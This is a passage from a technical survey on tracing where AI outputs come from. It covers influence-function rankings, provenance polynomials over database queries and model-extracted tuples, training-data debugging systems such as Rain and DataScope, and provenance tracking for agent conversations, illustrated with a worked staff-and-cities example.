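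The TracIn ranking that nearly eliminated the hidden rule in Qwen3-8B also succeeded without exact effects. Sindlinger and colleagues got more mixed results for grammar. They ranked training sentences by how much more each one favored a correct sentence than an incorrect one. For constructions such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the same construction. For reflexives such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, although a plain word search found sentences with reflexives every time. Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

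But rankings can also fail at the practical tasks meant to justify them. When Heo and colleagues selected instruction data for Llama-3.1-8B, choosing examples by standard influence scores worked worse than choosing at random, because the highest-scoring examples tended to resemble one another. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting data in language models.

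The accuracy a user needs depends on the decision. A developer looking for faulty data can inspect the top-ranked examples, delete them and retrain to see whether the fault disappears. The ranking only has to put enough of the right examples near the top, because the developer can catch its mistakes by retraining. Patterns across whole kinds of data may be reliable enough for this, since Lee and colleagues found they recurred from run to run.

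Paying an author according to a score allows no such check, and the payment depends on a single document. When Lee and colleagues scored the same text blocks in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the rankings had correlations of −0.01 to 0.09. An author's share would therefore depend almost entirely on which run the developer released.

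## Origins across several steps

Influence functions link an output directly to training examples, but many answers come from a chain of steps. An agent (a language model that works through a task by calling tools) may search for documents, copy facts from them into a table, query the table and summarize the result. To trace the summary back to the documents, a reader has to follow the links through every step.

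### Chains of known operators

When every step is a positive query, provenance polynomials compose by substitution. Suppose one query joins Staff with Teams and stores the three resulting rows under the symbols m1 (Ana), m2 (Ben) and m3 (Cai). A second query lists the cities in the stored table, and its answer, Oslo, has the polynomial m1 + m2 + m3. Replacing each symbol with the polynomial of its row gives r1s1 + r2s1 + r3s2, the same polynomial as a single query that does both steps. If the second query instead checks whether Ana and Ben work in the same city, m1m2 becomes r1r2s1², which shows that the answer uses the Red team's office twice. Substitution is correct because polynomials themselves form a commutative semiring, so the factorization theorem applies to them.

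*Putting Lipstick on Pig* (2012) brought database-style provenance to workflows, and *TrajectoryDB* (2026) lists later systems that record lineage during large data processing jobs or recompute it on demand. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) traces links in both directions. A backward trace finds the sources of a result, and a forward trace finds every result that a source contributed to. Someone who discovers an error in s1 needs the forward trace, which leads to m1, m2 and Oslo.

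### A model extracts the facts

A language model often fills the tables. For example, the police records project of Lin and colleagues aims to build a statewide database of the use of force from files that cover more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages.

For the company, suppose a model reads six sentences and extracts the five tuples, and the Oslo query then runs on them:

| Label | Sentence | Extracted tuples |
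|---|---|---|
| d1 | Ana and Ben are on the Red team. | r1 = d1, r2 = d1 |
| d2 | Cai is on the Blue team. | r3 = d2 |
| d3 | The Red team's office is in Oslo. | s1 = d3 + d4 |
| d4 | The Red team welcomed guests to its Oslo office. | (also s1) |
| d5 | The Blue team works in Harbor House. | s2 = d5 · d6 |
| d6 | Harbor House is in Oslo. | (also s2) |

Either d3 or d4 is enough for s1, while s2 needs both d5 and d6. Substituting the sentences into the Oslo polynomial gives

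d1(d3 + d4) + d1(d3 + d4) + d2d5d6 = 2d1d3 + 2d1d4 + d2d5d6

The minimal witnesses are now {d1, d3}, {d1, d4} and {d2, d5, d6}. Withdrawing d1 removes both Ana's and Ben's tuples, which the polynomial over tuples could not show.

The polynomial over tuples is exact, but the right-hand column of the table is an estimate. No operator rule produces that column, so it has to come from the model's own citations or from tests such as BLIP's, which search for a small part of a text that reproduces an answer. The sets of passages found by such tests can be combined safely if the system extracts each tuple in a separate, repeatable call. If one call processes all the documents, a set that suffices for r3 and another that suffices for s2 may fail when combined, because language models are not monotone, meaning that added text can change an answer.

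If the model misreads d6 and extracts (Blue, Bergen), the query returns two cities, Oslo with 2d1d3 + 2d1d4 and Bergen with d2d5d6. A reader who checks Bergen's three sentences will find the mistake, but the polynomial doesn't show it, because the false tuple did come from d5 and d6. If the model's reading is given its own symbol, e, Bergen's polynomial becomes e · d2d5d6. Setting e to 0 then removes the reading but keeps the documents.

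A correct tuple can also have wrong links. If the model already encodes where Harbor House is, a test may give s2 = d5, even though d5 alone does not support the tuple. A fact that the model misses has no symbol, so the answer cannot be traced to it.

*Relational Deep Dive* (Chao, Guan et al., 2025) describes a system that designs tables for a given question, has a model fill them from documents and then runs SQL. On difficult datasets, up to 30% of the extracted rows were wrong. The effect of such errors on an answer depends on its polynomial. If each of the five tuples is wrong with probability 0.3, independently, there is an 81% chance that Oslo has at least one derivation made only of correct tuples. For the question about staff from two different teams, whose derivations need four tuples each, the chance is 31%. Errors are unlikely to be independent, however. If Ana's and Ben's tuples,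 which share a sentence, are always right or wrong together, the 81% falls to 74%.

Chao and colleagues reduced the share of wrong rows to below 1%. Small classifiers use the extracting model's internal activations to flag doubtful values, which stronger models or people then correct. At an error rate of 1%, the two probabilities rise to 99.98% and 97%. Correcting the values matters as much as flagging them. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026), marking the errors in a table produced small and uncertain changes in the accuracy of models' answers over 154 cases, while repairing them improved accuracy much more for models that could run code.

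### Complaints about a query that calls a model

A query can also call a model while it runs, for example to count the customers who the model predicts will leave. If the count looks wrong, the cause may be false labels in the model's training data. Wu, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0*, presented Rain, an early system that traces such a complaint back to training examples. Its main method, Holistic, has five steps:

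1. Write the query result as a provenance polynomial over the model's predictions. For the count, this is the sum of the predictions yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 if the model predicts that customer i will leave.
2. Replace each prediction with its probability pᵢ(θ), which changes smoothly with the parameters θ. "x and y" becomes xy, "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), and "not x" becomes 1 − x.
3. If the user says that the result Q(θ) should be X, define q(θ) = (Q(θ) − X)².
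4. Use an influence function, with q as the measure, to rank training examples by how much their removal should lower q.
5. Delete the top ten, retrain the model and repeat.

The second step treats the parts of the polynomial as independent, so its result can be wrong and can depend on how the polynomial is written. If each tuple in the Oslo query is present with probability 1/2, the correct probability is 17/32, but the rule gives 37/64 when applied to r1s1 + r2s1 + r3s2. It gives the correct value when applied to the equivalent expression s1(r1 + r2) + r3s2, in which no symbol repeats.

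Rain's other method, TwoStep, first chooses the smallest set of predictions whose correction would satisfy the complaint, then looks for training examples that would change those predictions. If a count is one too low, changing any single "no" to "yes" fixes it, so the method may choose the wrong customer.

Wu, Flokas and colleagues changed training labels on purpose and measured how well each method found them, with 1 for a nearly perfect ranking. One model matched publication records and the other detected spam:

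| Method | Publications | Emails with "http" | Emails with "deal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest training loss | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Influence on the example's own loss | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| TwoStep | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Holistic | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

The methods without complaints did badly partly because a model can learn systematic errors so well that they no longer stand out. A complaint adds information from outside the training data, but it has to be right about whether the result should be higher or lower. Holistic still worked when the target value was wrong, but it performed poorly when the user asked for a lower count and the correct count was higher. Most of the tests used simple linear models, for which influence functions work best.

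*Enabling SQL-based Training Data Debugging for Federated Learning* (2021) extended Rain to federated learning, using encryption. In *Complaint-Driven Training Data Debugging at Interactive Speeds*, Flokas, Wu and colleagues (2022) made Rain up to 70,000 times faster and cut the time to process a complaint to about a millisecond.

### Queries that prepare training data

DataScope covers the opposite order, in which queries prepare the data and a model then trains on the result. Karlaš, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines*, use it to find the Shapley value of each source tuple for a measure such as the model's accuracy. Each prepared training example has a provenance polynomial:

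- **Map:** one source tuple becomes one example, with the polynomial aᵢ.
- **Fork:** one source tuple becomes several examples, such as rotated copies of an image, each with the polynomial aᵢ.
- **Join:** an example combines two source tuples and has the polynomial aᵢaⱼ.

If a model trained on the joined rows for Ana, Ben and Cai, deleting s1 would remove two of its three training examples.

Computing Shapley values for the real model would require retraining it on a huge number of subsets. DataScope replaces the model with a K-nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels a new case by the K most similar training examples. This classifier has no parameters to fit, so deletions require no retraining, and the polynomials show which neighbors remain. For example, if K = 1 and Cai's row is both the nearest to a test case and the only one with the right label, the classifier is right exactly when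 r3 and s2 are both present. These two tuples then each have a Shapley value of 1/2, and the others have 0.

Karlaš and colleagues prove that these values can be computed in polynomial time for all three kinds of pipeline if the measure is a sum over test cases. Many real pipelines also use statistics of the whole dataset, for example to rescale a column by its average. DataScope computes these statistics once and reuses them for every subset, so it ignores how a tuple affects other examples through these statistics.

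DataScope was up to 10,000 times faster than methods that sample subsets and retrain, and it was about as good or better at finding faulty data. But its Shapley values are exact only for the stand-in classifier and the simplified pipeline, so it can rank tuples well without giving any tuple's true value for the real model.

Payments based on such values are also a problem when some training data derive from other data. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) shows that if a dataset contains an exact copy of each example, the ordinary Shapley value gives the copy as much credit as the original. A copy that adds nothing would get a value of zero if the calculation counted only the orders in which the original comes first, but this requires knowing which one is the original.

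Programming languages can combine estimated facts with exact operators too. In *Scallop* (2023) and *Lobster* (2025), facts carry tags such as probabilities, and relational operators combine the tags by semiring rules. Scallop can also compute exact probabilities, which avoids the independence error but takes more computation. For operations without known rules, the XProv system in *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations* (2025) can learn the lineage after running the program. Learned lineage may be good enough for checking for information leaks, but reordering a program's steps requires exact lineage.

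### Execution records and evidence

An agent's developer can log every search, tool call and message. *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the web standards body W3C, provides a vocabulary for such logs. It distinguishes entities, such as documents and tables, from activities that use or create them and from agents responsible for them. An agent in PROV-DM may be a person. In the company's case, the extraction is an activity that used six sentences and generated five tuples.

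Such a log records exactly what entered the model's prompt, but not which parts the model used. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, therefore separates two kinds of record. Execution provenance is a graph of everything that happened in a run, including causal and procedural links. Evidence tracing keeps the links that show where content came from and whether something supports, contradicts or invalidates a claim. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting any claim, so it belongs in execution provenance but does not count as support in evidence tracing. Different runs can also have the same evidence, so nobody can reconstruct a run from its evidence alone. None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets that the survey catalogs tests the complete chain.

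A log also has to include the model's decisions, because running the model again may give different ones. *TOKI* (Wang, 2026) studies agents that use a model to choose between contradictory facts in memory, such as two medications for the same patient. Wang proves, within a formal model of database operations, that replays are consistent only if the system stores each decision and its inputs. The rejected fact also stays in the database with its provenance. A stored decision can then have a symbol in a polynomial, like the reading e in the Bergen example.

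### Tracing a conversation backward

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) estimates the missing links. In one example, an airline's assistant tells a customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. That claim rests on an earlier message in which the assistant judged the customer eligible, based on the customer's stated health reason and a booking record. Scoring the whole conversation in one pass instead ranks the cancellation confirmation highest, although it doesn't mention eligibility. Tang and colleagues call this failure provenance collapse, because messages that already incorporate the original sources obscure them.

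Tokengeist starts from a passage in the assistant's answer and works backward:

1. An attribution method scores all earlier messages, and Tokengeist keeps the top three.
2. If a message comes from the user or the system prompt, the trace ends there.
3. If it is a tool's result, a fixed link leads to the call that requested it.
4. If the assistant wrote it, Tokengeist repeats the scoring for that message, up to a depth of eight.
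5. At each message, it then drops links that score below 85% of the strongest one.

The tests cover 3,970 passages from 685 conversations. The table shows results with attention scores. The link score combines how many reported links are right with how many of the right links the method reports:

| Conversations | Model | Link score, one pass | Link score, Tokengeist | Original sources found, one pass | Original sources found, Tokengeist |
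|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFETTI | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 | 72.1 | 34.6% | 92.6% |
| ConFETTI | Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5 | 73.0 | 34.6% | 94.1% |
| TauBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3 | 52.5 | 18.6% | 89.1% |
| TauBench | Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6 | 55.0 | 16.0% | 88.5% |

The fixed links from tool results account for a third to a half of the gain in the link score but almost none of the gain in finding original sources. A method can find the right sources and still get the path to them wrong. With a different scoring method, Tokengeist found 77% of the sources on TauBench with Llama, but its link score was only 20. Errors also accumulate along a path. The longest path in a TauBench example averages about seven links, and if each link independently had a 90% chance of being right, all seven would be right only 48% of the time.

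Language models produced the reference graphs, and people checked only samples of them. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with these graphs does not measure what happened inside the model. On TauBench, GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations and a smaller model supplied the attention scores, so the scores describe how the smaller model processes the text. Tokengeist also beat a single pass when the same model wrote the text and supplied the scores. A provenance polynomial separates joint sources from alternatives, but GenProve's links do not, and neither would even a perfect graph.

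*LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) links single sentences instead of whole messages, without access to the model. For each output sentence, the system finds the most similar stretch of text in any input document. The output sentence inherits that text's sources, with the confidence in each multiplied by the similarity, and the system attributes the rest to the model's own knowledge. For example, if a sentence matches a web page with a similarity of 0.9, the page gets 0.9 and the model gets 0.1. If a later answer reuses the sentence with a similarity of 0.8, the page's share falls to 0.72 and the model's rises to 0.28.

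These numbers measure how closely the answer resembles each source, not whether the model used that source. The model's share rises when it paraphrases the page freely, even if every fact came from the page, and the page gets nearly all the credit when the model answers from memory but happens to match it. In tests on ten Chinese questions, the system identified the type of source (user prompt, web or model) for 66 to 79% of sentences, depending on the model. Hou and colleagues scored these answers against labels made for a different model's answers to the same questions, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

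### Derivations that a program can check

One way to keep estimates from passing as facts is to require a proof for every derived fact. Wang and Wu (2026), in *PAGR*, propose a retrieval system in which each statement has one of three statuses:

- **Base:** an admitted source directly supports the statement.
- **Derived:** the statement follows from base facts by declared rules and comes with a derivation that a program can check.
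- **Hypothesis:** the statement comes from a language model, a similarity score or any other process outside the rules.

Only new evidence or a valid derivation can change the status of a hypothesis, however high its score. The rules contain no negation, so adding base facts never removes a derived one. For the company, one rule could be "if a person is on a team and the team's office is in a city, the city has staff". The certificate for Oslo could then consist of this rule and the tuples r1 and s1, and it would correspond to the term r1s1 of the polynomial. A checker only has to confirm that both tuples are base facts and that the rule applies to them.

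Wang and Wu prove that every derived fact is true if all base facts are true and all rules are valid. The proof goes step by step, since a valid rule applied to true facts gives another true fact. The theorem assumes that the base facts are true and cannot prove that they are. If someone admits the misread tuple (Blue, Bergen) as a base fact, the certificate for "Bergen has staff" still passes every check.

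Under the proposal's definitions, a tuple that a language model extracts is only a hypothesis until someone or something confirms that the source supports it. A program can confirm that a quoted sentence occurs in the document, and it could reject (Blue, Bergen) if "Bergen" appears nowhere in the cited text. But if d6 read "Harbor House moved from Bergen to Oslo", both cities would pass that test, and choosing the right one would require understanding the sentence.
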